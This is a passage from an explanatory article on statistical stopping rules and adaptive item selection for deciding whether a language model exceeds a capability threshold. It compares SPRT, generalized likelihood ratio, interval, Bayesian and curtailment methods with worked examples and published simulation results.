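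Thompson explains that an item whose curve is steepest at the threshold also differs most between two points on either side of it. For a narrow region, Kullback–Leibler information is approximately 2δ² times Fisher information, so both measures rank items the same way. In the example with δ = 0.3 and a discrimination of 1, the exact Kullback–Leibler information is 0.0447 and the approximation is 0.0450. A tester can therefore use whichever measure is easier to calculate.

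The position of the threshold made far more difference to Lin and Spray's test lengths. With δ = 0.2, the average was about 65 items for a threshold of −0.32, 17 for 0.81 and 6 for 1.79. The simulated abilities were centred on zero, so few test takers were near the highest threshold and most failed within a few items.

### One order for every model

The threshold is fixed, so an item's information at the threshold doesn't change during the test. The tester can therefore rank the whole bank by this information once, before testing begins, and give every model the items in that order. An ordinary adaptive test can't do this because it picks the items that are most informative at the test taker's current estimated ability, which changes with every answer (Haring, 2014, *A Comparison of Three Statistical Testing Procedures for Computerized Classification Testing*).

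A fixed item order has practical advantages. The tester can print the two limits for the weighted score at each item number in advance, and anyone can check the verdict by hand. Models' answers are also easy to compare, because a model that stops after 20 items has answered the same first 20 items as a model that takes a longer test. By contrast, in ATLAS, an adaptive test for language models (Li, Tang and colleagues, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2026), test overlap between models was only 11% to 23%, depending on the benchmark.

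Items at the threshold work well even for a very strong model. For a model at θ = 2, with a threshold of 0 and no guessing, they raise the sum by 0.229 on average, and items matched to the model's own ability raise it by 0.228. Items halfway between would save about two of the 13 items the model needs. On four-option items, the average rise is 0.136 for items at the threshold and 0.060 for matched items, so the model needs about 22 items instead of 49. A very weak model would finish slightly sooner with easier items, after about 18 instead of 21. Tests are longest for models close to the threshold, and for those models the two approaches choose much the same items.

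The drawback is that the same few items are used repeatedly. In human exams, test takers pass them on, and for language models they may end up in training data. Lin and Spray tried a standard remedy, dividing the ranked bank into groups of five or ten items and drawing one at random from each group in turn. This made the tests longer, because the best items no longer always came first.

### From a percentage to an ability value

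If a release rule gives its threshold as a percentage, such as "half of the tasks", the tester converts it to an ability using the test characteristic curve, which is the average of all the item curves in the bank. In Lin and Spray's bank, a score of 41% corresponded to an ability of −0.32 and a score of 61% to 0.81, so a 50% threshold would fall between those two abilities.

The ability that a score of 50% corresponds to depends on the items in the bank. In the half-easy, half-hard bank, with difficulties of −2 and 2 and a discrimination of 1 throughout, it is 0 by symmetry. If the tester doubles the number of hard items, a model needs an ability of about 1.0 to get half of the bank right, so the same 50% rule sets a much stricter threshold.

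The edges also need to be converted to abilities. On the half-easy, half-hard bank, the running example's 40% and 60% correspond to abilities of −0.91 and 0.91 instead of −0.41 and 0.41, because the average curve rises more slowly when difficulties are spread out. A tester who sets δ to 0.3 out of habit would have to distinguish 47% from 53% on that bank, which takes far more items than distinguishing 40% from 60%.

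When the tester selects items by their information at the threshold, the percentage of correct answers no longer estimates the model's success rate on the whole bank. Without guessing, a model at the threshold gets about half of the selected items right whether the release rule sets the threshold at 50% or 80% of the bank, because the tester has left out the items that would show the difference, such as the easy ones that make up most of an 80% score. Readers need the ability scale to interpret the results.

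Li and colleagues tested the conversion in the other direction on real language models. They estimated each model's ability from a short adaptive test, then used the curve and the model's answers to predict its score on the whole benchmark. The average error was 4.8 percentage points after 70 items on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions, and about 2 points after 41 to 48 items on two other benchmarks. Some of this error comes from the short tests rather than the curve. In the running example, an error of 5 points is half the distance from the threshold to either edge, and it would be the whole distance if the edges were 45% and 55%.

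### Calibrating a bank on language models

Calibrating an item bank means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination, which for a language-model test requires answers from other models. The number of models needed depends on how much detail the tester wants. The standard error of an item's estimated difficulty is about 2/√n for n models in the best case, where only the difficulty is unknown and all the models have abilities close to it. That is 0.06 with 1,000 models and 0.49 with 17. The second figure is larger than the δ of 0.3 used above.

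Li and colleagues worked at the upper end of the range, fitting the three-parameter model to the answers of more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard on five benchmarks. They kept only models with complete answers and dropped the very weakest, whose near-zero scores made the estimates unstable. They also removed items that over 95% of models got right, items whose answers barely varied, and items on which success was only weakly correlated with a model's total score.

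Such filtering is sensible for measuring ability, but it can shift a percentage threshold. Items that nearly every model gets right are useless for telling models apart, yet they still count toward "half of the tasks". If the tester drops them and calculates the 50% point from the remaining items, the threshold rises. The conversion should therefore use the original bank, with at least rough curves for the discarded items.

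Fitting thousands of items at once would have taken too much computation, so Li and colleagues split each benchmark into sets of at least 100 items and calibrated each set separately. This gave each set its own scale, but all the models had answered all the items, so the researchers could use the models' results to put the sets on a common scale. They also checked how well the three-parameter model fitted the answers, and by conventional standards the fit was good or acceptable on all five benchmarks. The fit was very poor when they ran the same check on TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimated up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 models.

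A calibration is only useful if it holds for models that weren't used to produce it. Li and colleagues excluded all 321 models in the Mixtral family, which has a different architecture from most of the others, and calibrated a science benchmark on the remaining 3,296. The average error in predicted scores rose from about 3 percentage points to 4.5. In another test, they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and applied the calibration to 322 later ones. Errors in predicted scores were about the same as for Mixtral, but errors in estimated ability were roughly a third to a half higher than with a random split. These results are encouraging, but the models came from a public leaderboard and the benchmarks are old. A developer testing a new frontier model would be applying the calibration to a model stronger than any in the sample.

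Much smaller samples can work if the model of the items is simpler. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, used the one-parameter model and calibrated each bank on 17 language models, each run at four temperature settings (which control how random its answers are), for a total of 68 sets of answers. Four runs of one model are much more alike than the answers of four different models, so the effective sample is smaller than 68. The estimate of difficulty is a single formula:

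b = log((1 − average score) / average score)

Balkır and colleagues also removed items on which weaker models did better than stronger ones, because the one-parameter model can't represent them. They ranked models using continuous scores, so their success doesn't show that 17 models are enough to decide whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold when items are scored right or wrong.

Errors in individual item values partly cancel out over a whole test. Spray and Reckase (1987), in *The Effect of Item Parameter Estimation Error on Decisions*, added estimation error to the item values in simulated tests and found that it hardly changed the verdicts and made the tests only slightly longer. Filling a large bank may also take less work than calibrating every item with IRT. Thompson cites simulations in which testers calibrated only a small part of the bank with IRT and converted plain success rates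 into item values for the rest. These tests were as accurate and as short as tests that used the true item values.

Neither finding helps with items that no existing model can solve. If the average score on an item is zero, the formula above gives an infinite difficulty, and the tester learns only that the item is too hard for the calibration models. This is a serious problem for a threshold for a new dangerous capability, because the most useful items are those that a model at the threshold would get right half of the time, and there may not yet be any such model to calibrate them on.

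Calibration also costs money because every calibration model has to answer the entire bank. Balkır and colleagues calculate that their method pays for itself only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. A developer who can reuse published answers, as Li and colleagues did, avoids most of this cost. For a private bank that will be used on only a few models, drawing items at random and counting right and wrong answers is cheaper, even if each test takes twice as long.

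## What other rules can end a pass/fail test?

In the running example, a model that gets every item right must still answer eight items before Wald's rule ends the test, because the rule only compares 40% with 60%. The rule also sets no maximum test length. Educational researchers have developed several other stopping rules, some to fix these two weaknesses and some because they approached the decision differently.

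### Ability confidence intervals

The oldest alternative is Kingsbury and Weiss's interval method, which they call adaptive mastery testing. The test stops once a 95% interval around the estimated ability lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Until then, the computer gives the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate, and updates the estimate and interval after each answer. If the items run out first, the result depends on which side of the threshold the estimate is on.

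The interval narrows as information accumulates, because the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total Fisher information. If every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, each adds 0.25 to that total, so after n items the interval extends 3.92/√n to either side of the estimate. The test then needs 16 items to reach a verdict when the estimate is one unit from the threshold, 62 when it is half a unit away, and 1,537 when it is a tenth of a unit away.

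The tester doesn't have to choose an indifference region, and gets an ability estimate along with the verdict. But without an indifference region, testing a model close to the threshold may use every item in the bank. Kingsbury and Weiss also point out that a symmetric interval treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, while Wald's rule allows a different rate for each. Only the end of the interval nearer the threshold affects the verdict, so a one-sided interval is enough. Chang reports in *Application of Sequential Interval Estimation to Adaptive Mastery Testing* that one-sided intervals give shorter tests than two-sided or fixed-width intervals.

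Another weakness is that a 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value each time the tester checks it, and here the tester checks after every item. Confidence sequences, covered in a later section, are intervals that allow for repeated checks.

### The generalized likelihood ratio

The generalized likelihood ratio test uses Wald's boundaries with a different ratio. The tester finds the ability at or above the upper edge of the indifference region that makes the answers most probable, then does the same for abilities at or below the lower edge. The test divides the first probability by the second, whereas Wald's ratio uses the probabilities at the two edges themselves.

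*Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2011) gives an example with a threshold of −0.4 and edges at −0.5 and −0.3. The probability of the answers is 0.044 at the lower edge and 0.055 at the upper edge, so Wald's ratio is 0.055/0.044, or 1.25. The generalized ratio uses the highest probability at or beyond each edge. The best-fitting ability is 0.0, which is above the upper edge and has a probability of 0.062. Below the lower edge the probability only falls, so the generalized ratio still uses 0.044 there and comes to 0.062/0.044, or 1.41. If the edges were −0.8 and 0.0, the best-fitting ability would be at the upper edge and the two ratios would be equal.

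In the running example, the test using the generalized ratio stops after four right answers in a row. A model that never makes mistakes is certain to give them, while a model with 40% accuracy has a 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, chance of doing so. The ratio is therefore 39, above the boundary of 19. Wald's rule would require at least four more items.

However, a model at 40% starts with four right answers 2.6% of the time, and Wald's justification for the boundaries doesn't apply to a ratio whose upper level depends on the answers. By exact calculation, the error rate for models at 40% and 60% rises from 3.75% to 7.3%, while the average test length falls from 37 items to 29. A Wald test with the same 7.3% error rate would average about 27 items for those models. The generalized ratio therefore saves items only for models well outside the band, and a tester who wants to keep the original error rate has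 to raise the boundaries or set a minimum length.

### Bayesian decision rules

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the model's capability level, and updates it after each answer. They also assign a loss to each kind of wrong verdict and to each test item. The test stops when giving a verdict now has a lower expected loss than continuing. Lewis and Sheehan used Bayesian decision theory to design a computerized mastery test in 1990, and Vos and Rudner later studied related procedures.

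Suppose the model's accuracy is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and either wrong verdict is as bad as running 400 more items. Once right answers outnumber wrong ones by seven, the probability that the accuracy is 40% is 1/(1 + 1.5⁷), or 5.53%. Stopping with "exceeds" then has an expected loss of 0.0553 × 400, or 22.1 items. Continuing until one side leads by eight reduces the chance of an error to 3.75%, an expected loss of 15.0 items, but takes 5.9 more items on average. The total is 20.9, so the tester should continue.

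At a lead of eight, the expected loss from stopping is 15.0. Continuing to a lead of nine would raise it to 15.9 (10.1 from errors and 5.7 from further items), so with these losses the Bayesian rule stops the test at eight, as the rule of eight does.

The tester has to look more than one item ahead. At a lead of seven, the next answer changes the lead to six or eight, and the verdict would be "exceeds" either way. A tester who considered only that item would see no point in asking it, and would end every test after the first answer. The full calculation works backwards from the end of the test, as in Novikov and colleagues' method for the Kiefer–Weiss problem.

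The prior can change the verdict considerably. Suppose most earlier models were weak, so the tester gives a new model only a 10% chance of being at 60%. With the same losses, the best rule now stops with "exceeds" when right answers lead by thirteen and with "does not exceed" when wrong answers lead by three. A model that really is at 60% then gets "does not exceed" 30% of the time. These errors are rare overall if the prior is right, because few models are at 60%. But new models tend to be stronger than earlier ones, so a prior based on past results can make the test miss models that exceed the threshold. Kingsbury and Weiss's intervals also start from a prior, a bell curve centred on the average test taker, which pulls early estimates toward the average.

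### Setting a maximum length

In a truncated SPRT, the tester applies Wald's rule up to a maximum number of items and then gives whichever verdict the sum favours.

In the running example, suppose the maximum is 51 items, an odd number to prevent ties. For a model at 40% or 60%, about one test in five reaches the maximum. The average length falls from 37 items to 32, but the error rate rises from 3.75% to 7.9%, slightly more than the 7.4% for a fixed 51-item test.

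Error rates can rise much more when the maximum number of items is low for the chosen indifference region. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011), in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated a truncated SPRT with a real bank of 1,136 items, a maximum of 50 items per test, and an indifference region extending 0.25 to either side of a threshold of −1.32. The target for both error rates was 5%, but test takers at the upper edge of the region were classified as "does not exceed" 16.1% of the time. If the threshold marked a dangerous capability, the test would fail to flag about one in six models at that edge.

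A stricter target of 0.1% did not help. The false negative rate was 16.5%, because the boundaries were so far apart that nearly every test ran to the 50th item and was decided by the final rule, which chose the more probable edge.

Bartroff and colleagues lowered the false negative rate to 5% by changing the final rule, so that a test taker gets "does not exceed" at item 50 only if the evidence for it meets a cutoff they found by simulation. This didn't make the tests longer, but it raised the false positive rate at the lower edge from 17% to 40%. Fifty items were too few to separate the two edges with 5% error rates in both directions. A fixed 50-item test can achieve those rates only for abilities of −1.95 and −1.07, which are 0.88 apart. The original edges are 0.50 apart, so separating them would take roughly three times as many equally good items.

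They then combined this idea with the generalized ratio, in a test adapted from the statistics of clinical trials. It takes −1.95 as its lower level, since that is what 50 items can support, and stops from the fifth item onward under either of these conditions:

- The verdict is "does not exceed" if the estimate is below the upper edge and the answers are at least 40 times as probable at the estimate as at the upper edge.
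- The verdict is "exceeds" if the estimate is above −1.95 and the answers are at least 27 times as probable at the estimate as at −1.95.

At item 50, a ratio of 4 is enough for a verdict of "does not exceed". Otherwise, the verdict is "exceeds". Bartroff and colleagues set these limits by simulating 10,000 tests at a time, to split the 5% allowance for false negatives equally between the last item and all earlier items combined.

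This test averaged 24.5 items for test takers at the upper edge, compared with 44.2 for the truncated SPRT with the corrected final rule. For much stronger test takers, at −0.5, the averages were 12.6 and 27.6. The false positive rates at the original lower edge were about the same, at 41% and 40%. In a second simulation, no item could go to more than a quarter of test takers, and three content areas had to appear in fixed proportions. All the tests became longer, but the new one still used 37% to 52% fewer items for test takers at or above the upper edge.

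### Stopping when the verdict is unlikely to change

A test with a maximum length can stop early once the remaining items cannot change the verdict, which is called curtailment. *Shortening the Current Opioid Misuse Measure via computer-based testing* illustrates this with a questionnaire on which a total of 9 or more is a positive result. A respondent whose first seven answers score 1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 3 has already reached 9, and no later answer can lower the total.

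Curtailment never changes a verdict, but it usually shortens the test by only a few items. Under stochastic curtailment, as used in Finkelman (2003), *An Adaptation of Stochastic Curtailment to Truncate Wald’s SPRT*, the test also stops when the remaining items could change the verdict but probably won't. The tester chooses a limit, such as 5%, and after each answer calculates the probability that the final verdict would differ from the one the answers so far support. If this probability is below the limit, the test ends. The calculation requires knowing which items remain, so it is simplest when every model gets the items in the same order.

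Suppose a model in the running example has 23 right and 18 wrong answers after 41 items, with a maximum of 51. The verdict is currently "exceeds", and it will change only if the model gets two or fewer of the last ten items right. If the model's true success rate is the 56% observed so far, the probability of a change is 2.3%, so the test should stop.

However, 41 items give only a rough estimate of the true rate. Finkelman's method therefore uses a more cautious estimate, the end of a one-sided confidence interval nearer the threshold. With a 95% interval, that estimate is 43% here and the probability of a change becomes 12%, so the test should continue.

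When all items have equal weight, the probability comes from a short binomial sum. When items differ in discrimination, the verdict depends on a weighted score, and an exact calculation may have to consider every possible pattern of remaining answers, which is more than a million patterns with twenty items left. Testers can instead use a normal approximation, which needs only the mean and variance of the remaining score.

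The two methods can disagree when the probability is close to the limit. Suppose the model has 25 right and 22 wrong answers after 47 items, so the verdict will change only if it gets the last four all wrong. At its observed success rate of 53%, the exact probability of that is 4.8%, and the normal approximation gives 5.1%. With a 5% limit, the test would stop under the exact calculation but continue under the approximation. The choice of success rate matters far more. In the previous example, different rates gave probabilities of 2.3% and 12%.

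Finkelman (2008), in *On Using Stochastic Curtailment to Shorten the SPRT in Sequential Mastery Testing*, reports that stochastic curtailment shortens truncated tests without substantially raising their error rates. Wouda and Eggen (2009), in *Computerized Classification Testing in More Than Two Categories Using Stochastic Curtailment*, repeated his simulation with 300 artificial items and a maximum of 50 per test. Stochastic curtailment shortened the tests by 7 to 13 items on average, depending on ability, with the same percentage of correct verdicts. The reduction was largest near the threshold, where the SPRT is slowest.

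With a real bank of 250 mathematics items, stochastic curtailment saved only 0.42 items on average, and both versions gave 95.05% correct verdicts. Wouda and Eggen suspected that the saving was small because the bank had many highly discriminating items near the threshold. Removing the most discriminating items raised the saving to 2.7 items. This simulation also left less room for savings because the maximum was 40 items, curtailment could not begin until about the 20th item, and the limit was 2.5% instead of 5%. Stochastic curtailment therefore seems most useful when the items are weak and many tests would otherwise run to the maximum.

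Wouda and Eggen also tried the method with two thresholds, which divide test takers into three levels. It saved about one item at most, and the share of correct verdicts fell by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. Stochastic curtailment also works with other stopping rules. Huebner and Fina found in *The stochastically curtailed generalized likelihood ratio* that adding it to the generalized likelihood ratio could shorten tests in a wide variety of designs without making them less accurate.

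### Thompson's comparison

Any stopping rule can give a shorter test if more errors are allowed, so Thompson compared rules that were matched on accuracy. He simulated 10,000 test takers with normally distributed abilities and a bank of 500 items resembling four-option multiple-choice questions. The threshold was −0.5, which about 69% of test takers exceeded. The sequential tests used between 20 and 200 items.

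Thompson first ran the interval method with 95% intervals, then adjusted the indifference region of the other two rules until they gave about the same percentage of correct verdicts, which happened at δ = 0.3. He also ran them with δ = 0.2. The fixed tests used the items most informative at the threshold.

| Stopping rule | Average number of items | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized ratio, δ = 0.3 | 37.6 | 95.7% |
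| SPRT, δ = 0.3 | 39.3 | 95.7% |
| Intervals, standard error from the item curves | 51.7 | 95.7% |
| Intervals, standard error from the observed answers | 54.6 | 95.8% |
| Generalized ratio, δ = 0.2 | 48.4 | 96.1% |
| SPRT, δ = 0.2 | 55.8 | 96.2% |
| Fixed, 50 items | 50 | 93.5–93.6% |
| Fixed, 100 items | 100 | 95.1–95.2% |
| Fixed, 200 items | 200 | 96.1–96.2% |

The fixed tests have ranges because they were scored in two ways, by counting right answers and by estimating ability, though the choice of method made almost no difference. The sequential tests were at least as accurate as a 100-item fixed test while using little more than half as many items, and often fewer.

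The ranking of the sequential rules depends on the width of the indifference region, which is set by δ. At δ = 0.3, the SPRT needed 12 to 15 fewer items than the interval method. At δ = 0.2, it needed slightly more items but was about half a percentage point more accurate. A tester who picks δ without simulating the test first might therefore save no items compared with the interval method.

The generalized ratio saved about two items compared with the SPRT at δ = 0.3 and seven at δ = 0.2. In a second study with 300 items, it gave shorter tests when δ was 0.3 or less and performed the same as the SPRT for wider regions. These savings are much smaller than those Bartroff and colleagues found. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Thompson kept Wald's boundaries and required at least 20 items, so very strong and very weak test takers could not finish early. Bartroff and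 colleagues allowed a verdict after five items and also moved the lower level further away. The 20-item minimum probably also protected the generalized ratio from errors caused by a lucky start.

Thompson's second study also shows that accuracy can fall well short of the target. With 1% error targets, at most about 96% of verdicts were correct, and with wide indifference regions the figure fell to about 92%. He calls for more research on this gap. Much of it probably comes from test takers inside the indifference region, where Wald's error rates don't apply. With δ = 0.2, about 14% of his test takers were in that region.

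### Kingsbury and Weiss's comparison

In 1980, Kingsbury and Weiss found the opposite ranking on three of their four 100-item banks. In the first bank, all the items were identical. In the second they differed in difficulty, in the third also in discrimination, and in the fourth also in how easy they were to guess. Kingsbury and Weiss drew fixed tests of 10, 25 and 50 items from each bank, and the sequential procedures used the items from these tests.

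They measured accuracy by the correlation between the verdicts and the 500 simulated test takers' true status. A correlation of 1 means that every verdict is right. When half the test takers are above the threshold and the two kinds of error are about equally common, 0.8 corresponds to roughly 90% correct. These are the results with a maximum of 50 items:

| Item bank | Intervals | SPRT | Fixed test, scored with IRT |
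|---|---|---|---|
| Identical items | 0.87 (23.0 items) | 0.87 (15.4 items) | 0.86 (50 items) |
| Difficulty varies | 0.83 (27.2) | 0.70 (21.4) | 0.79 (50) |
| Discrimination also varies | 0.78 (24.1) | 0.72 (18.6) | 0.79 (50) |
| Guessing also varies | 0.79 (23.4) | 0.57 (15.7) | 0.80 (50) |

When all items were identical, the SPRT was the most efficient procedure. The intervals would have needed about 21 items to match the accuracy the SPRT reached with 15.4. On the other three banks, the SPRT gave the shortest tests but was less accurate than the intervals even at equal length. For the fourth bank, Kingsbury and Weiss estimated that with 15.7 items the intervals would reach a correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the SPRT.

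This is weak evidence against Wald's rule itself, because their SPRT counted right and wrong answers as if all items were alike, while the interval method used each item's IRT curve. The SPRT also took the items in a fixed order, and the first ten from the fourth bank happened to be hard, with an average difficulty of 1.25. The simulated answers came from the same IRT model that the intervals used, which also favored the intervals. The fixed test scored with IRT was slightly more accurate than the intervals on the last two banks, which suggests that using the item curves mattered more than the stopping rule. Kingsbury and Weiss recommended a comparison with an SPRT that also used these curves. Thompson's study made that comparison, and the SPRT did better at δ = 0.3.

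### Why the choice of items changes the ranking

In his study, Thompson paired the intervals with items matched to the current ability estimate, and the SPRT and the generalized ratio with items at the threshold. He cites earlier research showing that each rule is more efficient with the kind of item he paired it with.

An interval around a model's estimated ability shrinks fastest with items that are most informative at that ability, whereas Wald's sum reaches a decision fastest with items that best separate the two edges of the region around the threshold. The difference matters only for models far from the threshold.

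The table compares the SPRT with the other two rules by the approximate number of items each needs in the earlier example, where the model is at θ = 2, the threshold is 0, and the four-option items have a discrimination of 1. The calculations use δ = 0.3 and Wald's boundaries for 5% errors. The figures for the intervals and the generalized ratio assume that the estimate is close to the true ability.

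| Stopping rule | Items at the threshold | Items at the model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 13 | 7 |
| SPRT | 22 | 49 |
| Generalized ratio | 10 | 15 |

The generalized ratio gives the shortest tests and the SPRT the longest when items are at the threshold. With matched items, the intervals give the shortest tests and the SPRT takes seven times as long. A study that gives every rule the same items can therefore favour one of them. Bartroff and colleagues used matched items for all the tests in their main simulation, which put the SPRT at a disadvantage. In their second simulation, they drew the items from those most informative at the threshold and still found large savings over the SPRT, so item choice cannot fully explain the savings.

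The table also makes the intervals look better than they did in Thompson's study, because it describes a model far from the threshold, where his 20-item minimum removed most of the advantage of stopping early. Closer to the threshold, the test has to continue under the interval rule, while the indifference region allows the other two rules to end it.

Reusing the same items matters little if a developer has a private item bank and only a few models to test, so the natural choice is the SPRT or the generalized likelihood ratio test, with items targeted at the threshold. If the developer also wants to estimate the ability of models far from the threshold, it is better to match items to each model's estimated ability and use confidence intervals to decide when to stop.

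## When does a decision need fewer items than a precise score?

A developer who wants to know whether a model exceeds 50% could measure its success rate precisely and then compare the result with the threshold. If the tester draws n items at random and the true success rate is p, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side of the score. For a margin of h, the number of items is therefore

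n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

With a true rate near 50%, a score within ±5 points takes 385 items and a score within ±10 points takes 97. The rule of eight from the running example needs far fewer, even for a model exactly at the threshold:

| True success rate | Score within ±5 points | Verdict by the rule of eight, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 64 |
| 60% | 369 | 37 |
| 70% | 323 | 20 |
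| 80% | 246 | 13 |
| 90% | 139 | 10 |

Both columns fall, but for different reasons. A score takes the most items at 50% because a model's answers vary most there, whereas a verdict takes the most items at the threshold, which here is also 50%. If the threshold were 10%, with edges at 5% and 15%, a verdict on a model at 50% would take about seven items, while its score would still take 385.

### Two sources of the saving

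The table overstates the advantage of the sequential test, because a score within ±5 points also gives a more reliable verdict. A model with a true rate of 45% would score above half on 385 items only about 2% of the time, whereas the rule of eight gives it an "exceeds" verdict 17% of the time. *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (2022) makes a fairer comparison, between each sequential test and the shortest fixed-length test with the same error rates. The total saving is then the items saved by moving from the precise score to that fixed-length test, plus those saved by moving from that test to the sequential one.

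The first part of the reduction comes from asking a coarser question. A fixed-length test that distinguishes 40% from 60% with 5% error rates needs about 65 items, compared with 385 for the precise score. Most of this difference comes from doubling the margin from 5 to 10 points, which divides the number of items by about four, to 97. The remaining drop, from 97 to 65, comes from deciding instead of estimating. A 95% interval misses the true rate 2.5% of the time in each direction, but a verdict on a model at 40% can be wrong in only one direction, so the whole 5% allowance applies there. At the finer resolution, a test that distinguishes 45% from 55% needs 269 items instead of 385, so deciding instead of estimating requires only about 30% fewer items when the resolution stays the same.

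The second part of the saving comes from stopping early. For a model at either edge of the indifference region, the rule of eight needs 37 items on average, while a fixed-length test with the same real error rates needs about 77. That is a saving of 52%, and Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with those error rates can save more at the edges. The saving is 83% for a model at 80% and 17% for a model at 50%.

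The size of the first part depends on what the verdict has to mean. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a fixed-length test for showing that a model's failure rate is below a limit. The test controls how often a model exactly at the limit wrongly passes. In the running example, a model at exactly 50% should therefore get "exceeds" at most 5% of the time. With 77 items, a model then has to get at least 47 right, or about 61%. A model whose true rate is 60% would manage that a little less than half the time, and raising its chance to 95% takes about 268 items, roughly 3.5 times as many. A developer who needs evidence that a model is above 50%, and not merely above 40%, therefore loses most of the advantage over a score within ±5 points.

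### Savings for a group of models

How much a developer saves by stopping early depends on which models it tests. Consider two made-up groups of ten. In the first, the true success rates are spread evenly from 5% to 95%, in steps of ten points. In the second, they are bunched around the threshold, at 45% to 49% and 51% to 55%. These are the total numbers of items for each group:

| Group | Scores within ±5 points | Fixed-length verdicts | Rule of eight, on average |
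|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread | 3,850 | 770 | 232 |
| Bunched at the threshold | 3,850 | 770 | 590 |

The first two columns are the same for both groups because a tester who doesn't know the true rates has to plan for the worst case. Stopping early saves 70% of the fixed-length items for the spread group and 23% for the bunched group.

The verdicts on the bunched group are also less reliable. About 29% would put the model on the wrong side of 50%, compared with 3.5% for the spread group. The bunched group needs more than twice as many items as the spread group, even though the developer has agreed to accept either verdict for all ten bunched models. A developer may well face this situation if it sets a threshold just above its current best model's score and then tests each small improvement.

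### When the saving disappears

Stricter error rates can remove most of the remaining saving for the bunched group. With a target error rate of 0.1%, the sequential test averages 240 items for these models, only 5% fewer than the 251 in the fixed-length test.

A sequential test may also save no items if the item bank is small. With a bank of 100, the rule of eight would run out of items before reaching a verdict in about 18% of tests on a model at 50%, and in 3% of tests on a model at 40% or 60%. A narrower indifference region makes running out much more likely. GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks that Pilditch (2026) used in *Knowing When to Stop*, has 198 questions, too few for a fixed-length test to distinguish 45% from 55% with 5% error rates. A sequential test with an indifference region from 45% to 55% would need an average of 225 items for a model at 50%, so it would often use up the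 whole benchmark.

A test that stops early can also take longer than a fixed-length test, even though it uses fewer items. Suppose each item takes an hour and the developer can run 77 at once. The fixed-length test takes one hour, while the rule of eight, which gives items one at a time, takes an average of 37 hours for a model at 60%. For this reason, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation of language models, recommends reporting elapsed time separately from the number of items and model calls.

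If the tester gives items in batches of 20 and checks the lead after each batch, a test of a model at 80% ends after the first batch 91% of the time. It uses about 22 items on average, compared with 13 when testing one item at a time, but it usually takes one hour instead of 13. Checking less often doesn't raise the error rates, because the test still ends only when the lead is at least eight.

When items are expensive, the money saved can justify a slower test. Pilditch notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. At $200 per item, testing a model at 60% costs an average of $7,400 with the rule of eight and $15,400 with the fixed-length test.

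### Why the final score is biased

When a test stops under the rule of eight, the percentage of right answers depends only on the verdict and the length of the test. One side always leads by exactly eight at the end, so the score after n items is 50% plus or minus 400/n points. Reporting the percentage along with the verdict therefore tells readers only how many items the test used.

A model with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of getting the first eight items right, which ends the test with a score of 100%. The next possible scores are 90% after ten items, 83% after twelve and 79% after fourteen. Over many tests, the model's average score is 83.4%. A model with a true success rate of 60% averages about 65%.

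Scores for models above the threshold are too high on average because a lucky run of right answers ends the test before ordinary answers can bring the score back down. After an unlucky start, the test continues and later answers pull the score back up. The bias is reversed for models below the threshold. For a model at exactly 50%, the two effects cancel on average, but the final score in a single test is typically about 11 points too high or too low.

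The tester can correct the bias with a formula. The first answer on its own is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, though a very poor one, because the tester always asks the first item. To improve it, the tester can take all the possible series of answers that would have ended the test at the same point and work out what share of them begin with a right answer. For an "exceeds" verdict after n items with r right answers, ignoring the lower boundary, this share is

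7r / (8 × (n − 1))

The corrected estimate is 87.5% instead of 90% for nine right answers out of ten, and 79.5% instead of 83.3% for ten out of twelve. Eight out of eight stays at 100%. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, the corrected estimates average 80%, so the formula removes the bias, but their standard deviation is still 12 points because the test uses so few items.

A developer who also wants a precise score has to keep testing after the verdict. One way is to run all 385 items regardless of the answers and record the verdict when the lead first reaches eight. The score is then unbiased because the answers don't affect the number of items, but the only saving is that the developer gets the verdict sooner.

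Scoring only the models that get "exceeds", on 385 fresh items each, uses fewer items. In the spread group above, five of the ten models would need a score on average, and the total would be about 2,160 items, compared with 3,850 for scoring all ten. The scores have to exclude the items from the sequential test, because some models that got "exceeds" were just lucky on those items.

### Testing to a set precision

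Some tests stop early once the score is as precise as the tester wants, without aiming for a verdict. For example, optstop, a tool built by Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute, stops once a Bayesian interval around the estimated success rate is narrower than a set width, or once further testing barely narrows it.

Pilditch tried it in nine settings, most with 2,000 trials (ten attempts at each of 200 items). He ran every trial and recorded where the rule would have stopped. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, or 59% to 84% where answers were either right or wrong. In the pooled analysis, stopping early changed the score by only 0.03 points out of 100. The bias is much smaller than with the rule of eight because the width of the interval depends mainly on the number of trials and hardly on whether the model has just had a lucky run.

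These savings are relative to a plan that repeated every question ten times, and Pilditch expects smaller savings for designs with fewer trials. The comparison with the full run shows only that the remaining trials would have changed the result little. In a separate simulation of right-or-wrong items, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

Stopping at a set precision can end a test too early when the capability is rare. A model that has failed every attempt appears to have a precisely measured success rate near zero, although more attempts might produce a success. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which delays stopping.

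### Adaptive medical tests for language models

In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined a precision rule with adaptive item selection. Their item bank had 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national test for medical students. More than 40,000 students had supplied the answers used for calibration. The questions were not public, which reduced the risk that models had seen them in training.

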